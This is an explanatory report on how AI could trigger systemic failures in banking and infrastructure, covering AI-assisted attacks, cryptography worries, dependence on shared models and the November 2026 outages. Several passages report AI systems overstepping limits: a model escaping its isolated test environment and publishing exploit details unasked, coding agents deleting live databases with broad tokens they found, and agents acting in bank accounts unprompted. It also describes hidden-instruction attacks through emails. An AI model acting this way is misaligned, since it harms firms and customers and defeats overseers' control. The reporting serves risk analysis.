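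Electricity is the hardest of these to replace. A strong solar storm can destroy large transformers by driving currents through power lines, and the ITU estimates that replacing one takes 12 to 18 months. In 1989 a weaker storm blacked out Quebec for nine hours. Communications networks need power, and grid operators need working networks to coordinate a restart. Energy companies were among the customers that lost service when the Rogers network failed.

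A small power problem can cause a long outage. In the ITU's third scenario, a heatwave strains the grid and the cooling of data centres. A 14-minute power cut exposes a faulty backup supply at one data centre, which then takes 31 hours to recover. A clearing system used by shops fails for 19 hours, and smaller merchants close.

### How much disruption comes from knock-on effects?

To support its scenarios, the ITU report states that knock-on effects, rather than direct damage, cause up to 89% of digital disruptions from natural hazards. It attributes this figure to studies of observed outages. However, the paper it cites, *Infrastructure failure cascades quintuple risk of storm and flood-induced service disruptions* (Mühlhofer, Bresch and Koks, 2024), covers only floods and tropical cyclones, and it simulated disruptions rather than observing them. It modelled 700 past events in 30 countries,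 estimating which infrastructure each would damage, how failures would spread through connected networks and where people would lose services.

Knock-on failures accounted for 64–89% of the service disruptions, and the ITU quotes the top of that range. *Flood and Wind-Induced Basic Service Disruptions across the Globe* (2023), an earlier conference abstract by the same researchers, lists the services as power, healthcare, education, mobility and telecommunications, so they were not mainly digital. A flooded road that keeps a family from reaching a hospital would count as a disruption, even though no computer has failed.

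If knock-on effects cause 64% of disruption, the total is about 2.8 times the direct part (1 ÷ 0.36). At 89%, it is about 9 times (1 ÷ 0.11). A government that counted only flooded substations and broken masts would therefore badly underestimate how many people lose services. Mühlhofer and colleagues also found that in nearly three out of four events, disruption spread beyond the area hit by the storm or flood.

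The 89% is a share of the disruption after a storm or flood has done damage, not the chance that a failure will spread. A bank therefore cannot use it to estimate how likely a faulty update is to stop its competitors. Software faults also spread differently. A flood damages equipment in one area, while the CrowdStrike update reached computers around the world at once.

*Extreme flood and storm impacts propagation* (Diakakis, Besiou and colleagues, 2026) found that in storms and floods, energy, water and transport repeatedly started the chains of failure, while digital services were among the systems affected. Storms are therefore better evidence of how a power cut reaches a payment system than of how a software fault would spread from one bank to another.

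## How could AI-assisted attacks start a systemic failure?

The faulty CrowdStrike update stopped millions of computers because they all ran the same program. Shared software can give an attacker similar reach. Someone who finds a flaw in a program that hundreds of banks use may be able to break into any bank that has not fixed it. AI speeds up both finding and exploiting these flaws.

### The IMF's argument about scale

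In their June 2026 note for the IMF, Adrian and colleagues argue that AI adds to the danger mainly by letting attackers use familiar methods faster, more often and against more institutions at once, rather than by creating new kinds of attack. In the past, an attack through a flaw in widely used software might have hit one bank first, so the others had warning. If attackers can reach many banks within a few days, the same flaw could cause a common-mode failure.

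The number of banks at risk depends on how soon the attacks begin. Suppose 1,000 banks use a program whose maker announces a flaw and releases a software update, or patch, that fixes it. Every five days, half of the banks that still need the patch install it. After t days, 1,000 × 0.5^(t/5) banks remain vulnerable.

| Days from announcement to first attacks | Banks still vulnerable, out of 1,000 |
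|---|---|
| 30 | 16 |
| 10 | 250 |
| 5 | 500 |
| 1 | 871 |

The patching rate here is invented, and real banks' rates differ widely. If attackers find the flaw before the maker does, no patch exists and all 1,000 banks are vulnerable. Attackers also need to reach many banks at once. A team that spends a week on each bank would get into only a few before most had installed the patch, but a team with automated tools can work on many banks at the same time.

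Adrian and colleagues cite CrowdStrike, which reported that activity by attackers using AI rose 89% between 2024 and 2025. The average time intruders took to move from the first computer they entered to others on the same network fell by 65% to 29 minutes, which implies about 83 minutes a year earlier (29 ÷ 0.35). A bank that needs an hour to approve disconnecting a server would now often act too late. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and some of the 89% rise may reflect better detection of AI use.

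The IMF note also uses data from the website Zero Day Clock on the time between when a flaw is announced and when it is first confirmed to have been used in an attack. This time has become much shorter since 2018, and attackers now use a much larger share of flaws on or before the day they are announced. The trend is probably real, but the data may exaggerate it. If the site groups flaws by the year they were announced, a flaw announced in 2026 and first used in 2028 is not yet in the figures, so the times for recent years look shorter than they will once such cases are added.

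Yong (2026) argues in *When machines attack*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, that AI also lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks by reducing the expertise, time and money they need. Some attacks don't need a software flaw. Adrian and colleagues warn that fake recordings and false market stories, produced in large numbers, could undermine trust in banks already under stress.

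### What Claude Mythos Preview found

On 7 April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld the model from public release because of its hacking ability. Adrian and colleagues, summarizing Anthropic's account, report that the model found thousands of serious flaws, unknown to the software's makers, across every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system, for 27 years. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used set of video tools, for 16 years and had gone undetected through more than a million automated test runs.

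These results matter for banks because they concern software that many organisations share. They also suggest that neither the age of a program nor heavy testing is good evidence that it is safe.

Mythos Preview could also use the flaws it found. It scored 84% on a test of turning weaknesses in the Firefox browser into working attacks, compared with 15.2% for the previous best model. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, confirmed that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network without human help. A real bank could be harder to attack, because it may have staff watching for intruders and separate networks for its most important systems.

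Adrian and colleagues write that AI may be less effective against bank software built for a single institution. But they add that it can examine old programs in specialised languages that few human attackers know, and that many banks still depend on old software.

Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Anthropic did not train it specifically for this, so other developers were likely to reach a similar level, and OpenAI announced models with broadly similar abilities soon afterwards. Withholding one model gives defenders some time but does not remove the threat, and it depends on keeping the model contained. In a controlled test, Mythos Preview escaped from its isolated environment and reached the internet. It also published details of how to exploit a flaw, which nobody had asked it to do.

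In Anthropic's Project Glasswing, large technology and financial companies use such AI to find and repair flaws in software, including open-source software. Adrian and colleagues see promise in this but worry that the benefits will go to a few firms and countries. Banks in poorer countries run much of the same software but often have fewer security staff and may install patches later. Many also buy financial software from small suppliers that are slow to repair it.

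### The attacks of autumn 2026

By late 2026, governments had confirmed that attackers were using AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to take actions over many steps. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers had combined cheap AI models with software designed for authorised security testing. Organisations in several sectors reported incidents.

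The United States had similar cases. The FBI warned on 5 December, in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), that attackers had been using AI against organisations around the world since at least October. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's official term for AI.) CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). The evidence is weaker for an October attack on the European Commission, because Martin writes only that one of these tools was "reportedly" behind it.

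Most of the harm the agencies described fell well short of a systemic failure. The FBI described AI helping attackers at each stage up to the theft of data. Stolen data can lead to fraud, but a bank whose customer records have been copied can still make payments. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports the NCSC's finding that some attacks caused downtime and others gave attackers a foothold in a network. A foothold is more worrying for payments, because an intruder who keeps access may later be able to lock or delete data.

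The FBI said the attacks had reached "multiple critical infrastructure sectors", among which it counts government and law enforcement. An intruder who steals files from an office in one of these sectors may not have come close to reaching the machines that deliver electricity or settle payments.

The autumn attacks support only part of the IMF's argument. They were fast, cheap and numerous, but the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new. It gave the example of a forgotten access key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but can now be found by an AI agent in minutes. Such a key does not usually open another company's systems, so attacks of this kind produce many separate incidents. The IMF's main fear is a single flaw that exposes many institutions at once.

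This may also explain why two NCSC statements appear to conflict. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 3 November officials pointed to a surge in newly discovered flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in their use. Three weeks later the NCSC reported the marked rise in attacks. Both can be true if the attackers were mainly using old flaws. The NCSC had earlier predicted roughly this, saying that by 2027 AI would almost certainly help attackers use known flaws against systems that their owners had not updated.

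A weakness at one company can cause widespread damage if that company supplies many others. One recent compromise affected more than 2,250 customers of a shared technology service, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Warns AI Hackers Need Three Hours. Can Companies Stop Them?* (2026). An attacker who disabled such a supplier could interrupt its customers' services without breaking into the customers' systems.

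The most capable models can do more than the cheap ones behind many of the autumn attacks. On 1 December the NCSC reported that two AI models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The testers had not planted a flaw for the models to find. In *Cyber chief*, a November press release, the NCSC forecast AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years.

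### What defenders gain from the same models

A model that can help an attacker find a software flaw can also help the software's maker find it. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that large technology companies were repairing hundreds of flaws in a single update. Developers of the Linux kernel, which runs many of the world's servers, had patched more than a thousand in the previous month. Shared software helps defenders here because one patch can protect every customer that installs it.

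Customers still have to install a patch. The Record reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers old flaws. A bank has to find every computer that runs the affected program and check that the patch does not break anything, while an attacker needs only one computer that the bank has missed. The NCSC now advises organisations to install urgent patches within hours, although a rushed patch can cause an outage.

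David Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough to work alone. This advantage may be temporary. If software makers use AI to find most flaws before they release a program, attackers will have fewer left to discover, although banks that run old software would be the last to benefit.

The NCSC said that good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen so far. The AI tools also generated a lot of unusual traffic, which made them easy to detect, though the agency warned that future tools might be stealthier. Its assessment is reassuring about the autumn attacks, but less so about a flaw that nobody has yet repaired, because a bank can install every available patch and still be vulnerable to it.

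The FBI recommends several defences that work even when the flaw is unknown. Organisations can put fewer systems on the public internet, which leaves attackers fewer places to start. They can replace permanent passwords for software with temporary ones that permit only a specific task. They can also cut off compromised accounts automatically and let staff review the decision afterwards. Automatic cut-offs would help against an intruder who moves in minutes, but a false alarm could lock out a legitimate payment service, so a bank would need to test the rules carefully.

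An attacker can also hide instructions in an email or invoice that a bank's own AI tool reads. The FBI therefore advises that any tool reading outside material should be unable to make payments or change records without a person's approval.

### If AI weakens digital signatures

A bank's own precautions cannot fix a weakness in the mathematics that all banks use. Digital certificates depend on digital signatures, which use a pair of linked keys. The owner signs a message with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. The system is secure only if nobody can work out the private key from the public one.

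In RSA, one of the most common methods, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone who finds the two primes can calculate the private key. Finding the primes is easy for a small number such as 3,233 (53 × 61), but the number in an RSA key commonly has more than 600 digits. Elliptic curve cryptography, the other main method, relies on a different, also very hard, problem.

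An attacker who could calculate private keys could forge a certificate, and a customer's phone would accept a false website as the bank's. The attacker could also sign a harmful software update so that computers would install it as genuine. Banks that rely on signatures to authenticate payment instructions could no longer be sure which instructions were real. Even if their ledgers were intact, they would probably have to stop accepting some instructions until they could check them another way. Many banks could have to do this on the same day because they use the same few signature methods.

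Concern that AI-assisted attacks could start a systemic failure rose sharply in the first days of December 2026. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that AI companies had told the US government about discoveries that affected the security of some cryptography in use. The National Security Agency (NSA) and two other government bodies said these discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The agencies did not identify the affected systems (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

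Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, went further and told people to assume that the discoveries affected any system using RSA or elliptic curves. But Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had broken modern encryption. Prince had been briefed on the discoveries, so he may have known more than outside experts. He also had a commercial interest. Cloudflare provides newer forms of encryption, and its shares rose 15% the next day, as Landymore (2026) reported in *The CEO of Cloudflare Is “Vagueposting About the End of the Internet*.

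A few days earlier, Anthropic had published attacks on several forms of encryption designed to resist future quantum computers, which could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Landymore explains that the attacks did not endanger working systems because nobody could carry them out in practice.

An attack on encryption can be a major mathematical advance and still be too slow for a thief to use. If breaking a key takes 2^128 steps and a new method reduces this to 2^100, the work falls by a factor of about 268 million, but a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. If a later improvement reduced the work to 2^80 steps, the same computer would finish in two weeks. Banks therefore have reason to prepare before an attack becomes practical.

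Doubts about cryptography can cause losses even if nobody forges a signature. Bitcoin fell by as much as 14%, from about $59,300 to nearly $50,900, after Cloudflare CEO Matthew Prince posted warnings about encryption (Torpey, 2026, *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning*). A sell-off was already under way, so his posts were not the only cause. Bitcoin is also more exposed to forged signatures than a bank deposit is, because a valid signature is enough to move bitcoin, while a bank can ask for other proof of identity and may be able to reverse a false entry in its ledger.

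The NSA wants operators of sensitive government systems to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption methods. Anthropic's results show why a bank should not treat any of these methods as permanent, since researchers may find weaknesses in them too. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) emphasises being able to switch methods quickly. A bank with this ability would know where it uses each method and could replace it without rebuilding the surrounding software.

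Customers can do little beyond keeping their devices up to date. Erica Portnoy, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said people with a current browser should have nothing to worry about if their bank has done its job, as Skinner reported in *How to Protect Yourself Online After Cloudfare's Warning Over AI Encryption*. Banks rely on their suppliers for much of that job. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, the four companies the UK Treasury named as critical third parties, all support a faster move to the new methods.

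## How could AI start a systemic failure without an attacker?

AI could also start a systemic failure by accident. An AI agent could damage a live system while trying to fix it. A model that many banks rent could fail or change, or many AI systems could make the same financial decision at once.

### Destructive changes by AI agents

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains that the user of an AI agent sets a goal and the agent chooses how to reach it. An agent with permission to change live systems can therefore take a step that its user never considered.

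An AI coding agent deleted the live database of the software company PocketOS in nine seconds on 24 April 2026, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Car rental firms use PocketOS's software to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The agent, Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a separate test copy of the system. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the backups stored with the database were also deleted.

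The cloud company Railway hosted the database. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that nobody had told the agent to delete anything. While trying to fix an unrelated problem, the agent found an access token, a kind of password for software, on the user's computer. The token gave it control of everything in the customer's Railway account, although Railway also offered tokens with narrower access. Someone who deleted a database through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but when a program sent the same command, the deletion was immediate.

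Railway kept further copies elsewhere and had recovered the data by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to programs as well. In July, Claude Opus 5 wrongly treated another developer's live database as a test copy and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data, according to Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026).

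A similar mistake could do more damage at a company that supplies thousands of others. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro, the company's coding agent, make changes to a system that customers used. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption in December 2025, according to Reuters' summary of the report. The Stack noted that the newspaper's sources were four Amazon employees.

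Amazon disputes this account. It blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and says any other tool or a manual action could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* places that region in China. Amazon says no customers contacted it about the interruption and calls the newspaper's report of a second outage "entirely false". It also told The Stack that Kiro asks for permission before acting unless the user changes that setting.

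The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because the Financial Times describes what the agent did and Amazon explains why it was able to. Amazon did not say in its statement whether Kiro deleted the environment. If Kiro did, its choice and the engineer's excessive permissions were both causes. Amazon now requires a colleague to review access to live systems, which would be sensible either way.

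Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could make the same mistake, but agents can issue far more commands. Suppose people and agents both make a destructive mistake once in every million commands. An engineer who enters 100 commands a day would make one about every 27 years, while a company whose agents issue 100,000 a day would have one every ten days.

Some engineers want agents to have more operating rights. Boris Tane, who has started a company to pursue the idea, argues that agents should respond first when a system fails and call a person only if they cannot fix it. This could shorten some outages, such as the one at Rogers, where engineers took about 14 hours to find the cause. But Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, points out that such an agent would be part of a control system, which constantly adjusts other systems to keep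 them working. He considers AI agents the most complex software ever built, and much simpler control systems contributed to the 2025 AWS outage and the 2021 Facebook outage.

An undo period protects data, but it would not have prevented the Rogers outage, because the core network failed within 15 minutes of the faulty change. To cause a failure on that scale, an agent would need control of a component that many firms share. Limits on an agent's access can also fail, as in July 2026, when agents being tested at OpenAI reached outside systems.

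Banks have given their own AI agents little freedom so far. In a 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), 80% of firms used AI agents but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. These figures come from 凤凰网's *英国央行调查：80%金融机构已用AI智能体，仅2%赋予高自主权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times. For now, the greater danger is probably an agent at one of the banks' suppliers.

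People may also make damaging changes in response to AI findings. Some patches for flaws that AI uncovered have caused system failures, as Forlini (2026) reported in *'A failure of implementation'*.

### Dependence on shared AI models

Many banks use AI models that other companies built and run. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has identified reliance on a few suppliers as a key vulnerability. Financial firms would struggle to find the money and staff to develop their own generative AI, which produces text, code or images. Without an outside model, many would have no generative AI at all, according to the FSB report quoted in Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025).

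The harm from an outage would depend on what banks use the models for. In 2025 the FSB found "apparently limited use for critical functions", as QA Financial reported. *AI Infrastructure and Data Centre Risks for Canadian Financial Institutions* (Collins, 2026) describes AI as deeply embedded in Canadian finance, for tasks such as credit scoring, trading, customer service and detecting money laundering. Both descriptions can be right, because the FSB was writing about generative AI, while Collins includes older kinds of machine learning, some of which banks may run themselves.

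If a bank used an outside model for one of these functions, an outage at the provider could have the following effects:

| Function | What an outage would do | What the bank could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-service chatbot | Customers get no answers online | Direct them to call centres, with longer waits |
| Credit scoring and loan applications | New loans wait | Use an older scoring formula or let staff decide |
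| Checks for fraud and money laundering | Payments arrive without a risk score | Apply simpler rules, hold payments or let them through unchecked |
| Trading and risk management | Traders lose forecasts and risk estimates | Trade less or use an older model |

These effects are inferences from what each function does, not records of past outages. The most worrying is the effect on payment checks. The bank's ledger and settlement between banks would still work, but the bank would have to choose between delaying payments and accepting more fraud. Staff could not simply take over the checks. If a bank screened 2 million payments a day and a person needed two minutes for each, the work would require about 67,000 hours a day, or more than 8,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Collins warns that cloud failures increasingly threaten functions that staff cannot easily perform by hand.

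Collins writes that AWS, Microsoft and Google host most of the AI systems used by Canadian financial firms. An outage at one of them could stop both a bank's app and the chatbot meant to help customers who can't use the app.

A model can also cause trouble while it is still running. Suppose a provider updates a fraud model, and it starts wrongly blocking 1 in 50 legitimate payments, up from 1 in 1,000. A bank with 5 million legitimate payments a day would go from blocking 5,000 to blocking 100,000, and customers would complain within hours. If the update instead let slightly more fraud through, the bank might not notice for weeks, because the model would still be returning scores as usual. 凤凰网 raises the possibility that one faulty update could make several firms' trading systems miscalculate risk at the same time.

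A bank may have no warning of such a fault. As Reed and colleagues explain, a supplier may be unaware of a weakness or may keep it confidential. Some faults arise only when one company's model runs inside another company's product, so neither company would find them by testing its own part.

### What surveys show about reliance on a few suppliers

The Bank of England and FCA survey *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that third parties supplied a third of firms' AI uses, up from 17% in 2022. The three most common suppliers of each type made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms reported, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers.

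In the 2026 survey, third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that UK financial firms considered most important (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported (凤凰网).

The earlier figure of a third covers all uses of AI, while the later 53% covers only the most important systems, so the rise is not a trend. The 79% is the three companies' share of relationships, not of work, so a small trial may count as much as a system that checks every payment. The 2024 figures suggest that models were less concentrated than cloud computing.

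Only 24% of the roughly 100 firms that completed the survey said they understood their third-party AI systems in depth, and 81% said they relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. Because the firms reported on themselves, the true level of understanding could be lower.

### Many systems making the same decision

A model can work as intended and still contribute to a failure if many firms act on its output at once. *Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, a summary from the Bank for International Settlements, warns that widespread use of similar models and training data could make markets move together. For example, ten investment funds might trade on models that recommend selling a bond in response to the same news. One fund's sale would barely affect the price, but ten sales at once could push it down sharply. If the models also recommend selling when the price falls,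 the funds will sell again.

凤凰网 reports on a simulation at the Wharton School, an American business school, in which AI trading programs could end up manipulating prices without communicating, simply by responding repeatedly to each other's trades. This suggests that firms could end up acting together without intending to. It does not show that their systems would all sell in a panic, which is the greater danger to financial stability. 凤凰网 also does not describe the programs as language models, so the result is only indirect evidence about AI agents built on such models.

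The result may also be a poor guide to real markets, where pension funds, banks and companies trade for different reasons and exchanges can pause trading when prices move too fast. Two firms that use the same language model may give it different data and instructions, but models trained on much the same text could still interpret a piece of news in the same way.

For now, people make most of the final decisions. Fewer than one in ten firms in the 2026 survey expected AI agents to carry out trades within the next year. 凤凰网 reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions by itself. But human approval may not keep firms' decisions independent if traders at different firms consult the same model. Reed and colleagues warn that people may eventually approve an AI system's suggestions without using their own judgement.

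Correlated lending decisions would cause slower damage. If many lenders bought the same credit model and an update rated self-employed people as riskier, all of them could refuse the same self-employed applicant. Small businesses that needed to renew their loans might run out of money, even though no computer had failed. A group set up by the Bank of England and the FCA is studying the use of AI in credit assessment and trading, and the reliance on a few model providers.

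AI assistants could make bank deposits move much faster. Suppose a bank has £20 billion of deposits and £2 billion of liquid assets. Customers with £3 billion of those deposits have told AI assistants to move their savings to whichever bank pays the most interest. People who do this themselves may take weeks, and many never get round to it. If the assistants all respond to a competitor's new rate on the same morning, the bank has to pay out £3 billion that day and is £1 billion short, even if its loans are sound. A false report that the bank was in trouble could have the same effect. The bank could slow the withdrawals with transfer limits or notice periods, and it might be able to borrow from the central bank.

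### Unvetted agents in bank accounts

Some bank customers have already given AI agents access to their accounts. In October 2026, major US banks were detecting outside agents they had not vetted, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop*. Usually the customer had given the agent a username and password, which most banks forbid. In other cases, agents contacted call centres or appeared to act without the customer's instructions.

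The evidence that agents acted independently is weak. Mills relies on unnamed sources and does not say how many accounts were involved or how much money was lost. Many banks also cannot tell whether a customer directed an agent's action, so an agent that seems to be acting alone may be following instructions the bank cannot see. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", but that statement may not cover agents that customers had invited in. According to Mills's sources, the bank has begun blocking outside agents.

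JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are also restricting agents. But an agent that logs in with a customer's password can be hard to tell apart from the customer, so a bank that blocks agents too aggressively may lock out real customers.

Most banks now allow read-only access or are moving towards it. An agent with this access can see a balance but cannot move money, so it could not make the sudden automatic withdrawals in the deposit example. Customers could still withdraw money themselves on an agent's advice, though probably more slowly. The restriction works only if customers stop sharing their passwords, since an agent with a full login may be able to do anything the customer can. Some banks are therefore planning how to secure accounts quickly and restore customers' access after a serious incident.

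## What happened in the outages of November 2026, and what part did AI play?

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, seven large American organisations lost important computer services. The failures delayed email and bank transfers, halted flights nationwide and disrupted the NSA's classified internal network. Banks and the NSA reportedly told Congress that the outages came from a rush to patch flaws that AI had found. If so, AI contributed to the outages without attacking or operating any of the systems. But the NSA outage is the only one that officials have publicly confirmed was caused by a patch.

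### Six days of outages

The most widespread outage began at 11:20 am Eastern time on Thursday 12 November, when many Microsoft 365 users lost access to their email. It lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026). Gioino's *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (2026) reports that it reached more than 70 countries. Americans filed nearly 3.9 million reports about it on Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about service failures. Messages arrived late but were not lost, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

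Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the failure to a Windows defect in the setup used by its email service. The defect made servers stop responding under heavy load. That day, planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams (Microsoft's meeting service) had moved onto the email system's gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft says its systems could have handled these conditions without the defect.

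Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was missing at the start, so each remaining server carried about 16% more traffic (1 ÷ 0.86) even before the Teams traffic arrived. As servers failed, the system automatically moved their traffic to those still working, adding to their load. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding.

At about 3:30 pm on Friday 13 November, a telecommunications failure at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) destabilised 17 of its 22 regional air traffic control centres. The FAA halted flights nationwide for more than four hours, only the second such halt since September 2001, according to ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026). Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though the FAA said the halt did not cause all of them.

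The FAA's network had been receiving 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. The FAA's initial investigation pointed to a radar site in Texas and a radio site in Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris was installing a new router. Officials told ABC News that the work in Arkansas had flooded the network with data and overwhelmed an older system.

Workday, whose software employers use for payroll and timekeeping, also failed that Friday. Its disaster recovery site, a second set of computers meant to take over in an emergency, unexpectedly wrote to the live databases, as Hochstein (2026) recounts in *Incidents in the news*. This left the records inconsistent, so Workday took all customers on one of its main systems offline while it investigated. It is unclear how long they were offline.

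On Monday 16 November, a fault at JPMorgan Chase delayed transfers through Zelle, a service for sending money between American bank accounts. The bank attributed the fault to a software bug in "on-premise hardware systems", meaning computers at its own sites. Chase drew about 90,000 complaints on Downdetector, roughly 165 times its normal level and more than twice as many as any other US bank outage in 2026. Wells Fargo customers also had trouble reaching their money. U.S. Bank said the fault had not directly affected its systems but could delay payments involving another bank. Processing at Chase returned to normal later that day.

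United Airlines had an outage of about 90 minutes on the same Monday. Pilots lost access to several applications, including the messaging system and the one that supplies an aircraft's final weight before departure. United delayed flights and blamed a "technology issue", but did not explain what had gone wrong.

Apple Pay, iCloud and the App Store failed on the morning of Tuesday 17 November. Apple blamed an internal update but did not describe it or say how many people lost service. Downdetector received about 81,000 complaints, and Apple listed every problem as resolved by 6 pm.

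The NSA confirmed on the same day that NSANet, the internal network its staff use to exchange classified information, had slowed down. The disruption lasted three days, according to *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026). The agency attributed it to "scheduled routine maintenance" and said its most important work had continued.

### The explanation given to Congress

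On 18 November the Washington Sun reported that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that rushed software fixes had caused the outages (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes for AI-found flaws*). Banks and government agencies were using AI models to search their own systems for flaws. The models found a great many, and the organisations hurried to fix them because attackers had similar tools. A congressional official said they were installing more patches at once "than the system was designed for".

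The number of patches had grown. Microsoft's monthly update for October 2026 fixed about 1,400 security flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier. According to Forlini, Bank of America disclosed in October that it had hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff on repairing flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model.

Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, later gave much the same explanation in public. *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reports that on 24 November he blamed the recent banking problems on AI cybersecurity patching in real time and assured customers that their money was safe. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, also linked the outages at the NSA and the banks to botched patches.

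Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security secretary, was less specific. He said organisations were putting "new technology" on top of "really old computer systems", which overwhelmed them (Tangermann, 2026, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI That Caused*). His description could apply to a security patch on an old bank computer or a new router on the FAA's network.

The Washington Sun relied on three unnamed people who knew about the private talks. Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026) rated the claim misleading because the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA had given different explanations in public. That criticism is fair for the FAA but too strong for the NSA, since installing a patch is routine maintenance.

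### Which outages involved a security patch?

The evidence differs greatly from one outage to the next:

| Outage | Evidence that a security patch contributed |
|---|---|
| NSA | The Director of National Intelligence confirmed it |
| Chase | Warner's office and Moynihan blamed patches for banking outages, but Chase mentioned only a software bug |
| Microsoft 365 | Disputed |
| Apple | An update caused the outage, but its purpose is unknown |
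| FAA | None; the initial findings point to a router installation |
| Workday | None; the company blamed its recovery site |
| United Airlines | None; the cause is unknown |

The NSA was patching flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. On 21 October US agencies had told organisations to update PHP immediately or take their systems offline (DiMolfetta 2026, *Critical flaws in ubiquitous website software draw urgent warning from NSA, FBI*). By the next day Cloudflare had seen millions of attempts to exploit the flaws (DiMolfetta 2026, *PHP flaws draw millions of hacking attempts amid global push for fixes*). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, later said that patching had caused some of the NSA's systems "to not come back up ... as expected".

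Clayton's remark establishes that a patch caused the NSA outage, but not that AI found the flaws in PHP. The evidence for AI's part is weaker and comes mainly from Warner's office and the Washington Sun's unnamed sources. Even if a person found the flaws, the outage could still count as an AI-driven failure, because AI-assisted attacks were making every known flaw more urgent to fix.

The public statements about Chase are compatible, because a patch can introduce a bug. But a bug can also go unnoticed for months until something triggers it. Moynihan runs a different bank and was speaking about banking problems in general, so he was not diagnosing what went wrong at Chase. Warner may have received confidential briefings, but his office gave no technical details.

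Accounts conflict on whether AI played a part in the Microsoft outage. Grech (2026) writes in *Six Days in November*, a blog post about the outages, that Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella blamed a rush to patch flaws found by AI. Microsoft said on its status page that the outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents". In its detailed final report, the company attributed the failure to the Windows defect and the unusual load. That report is better evidence than a second-hand account of Nadella's remarks.

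Patching could still have contributed in two ways. A July update introduced the defect, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026), and that update may have included security repairs. The maintenance that reduced capacity in November may also have included security repairs. Only the November maintenance could have been part of the autumn rush, since the defect dated from July.

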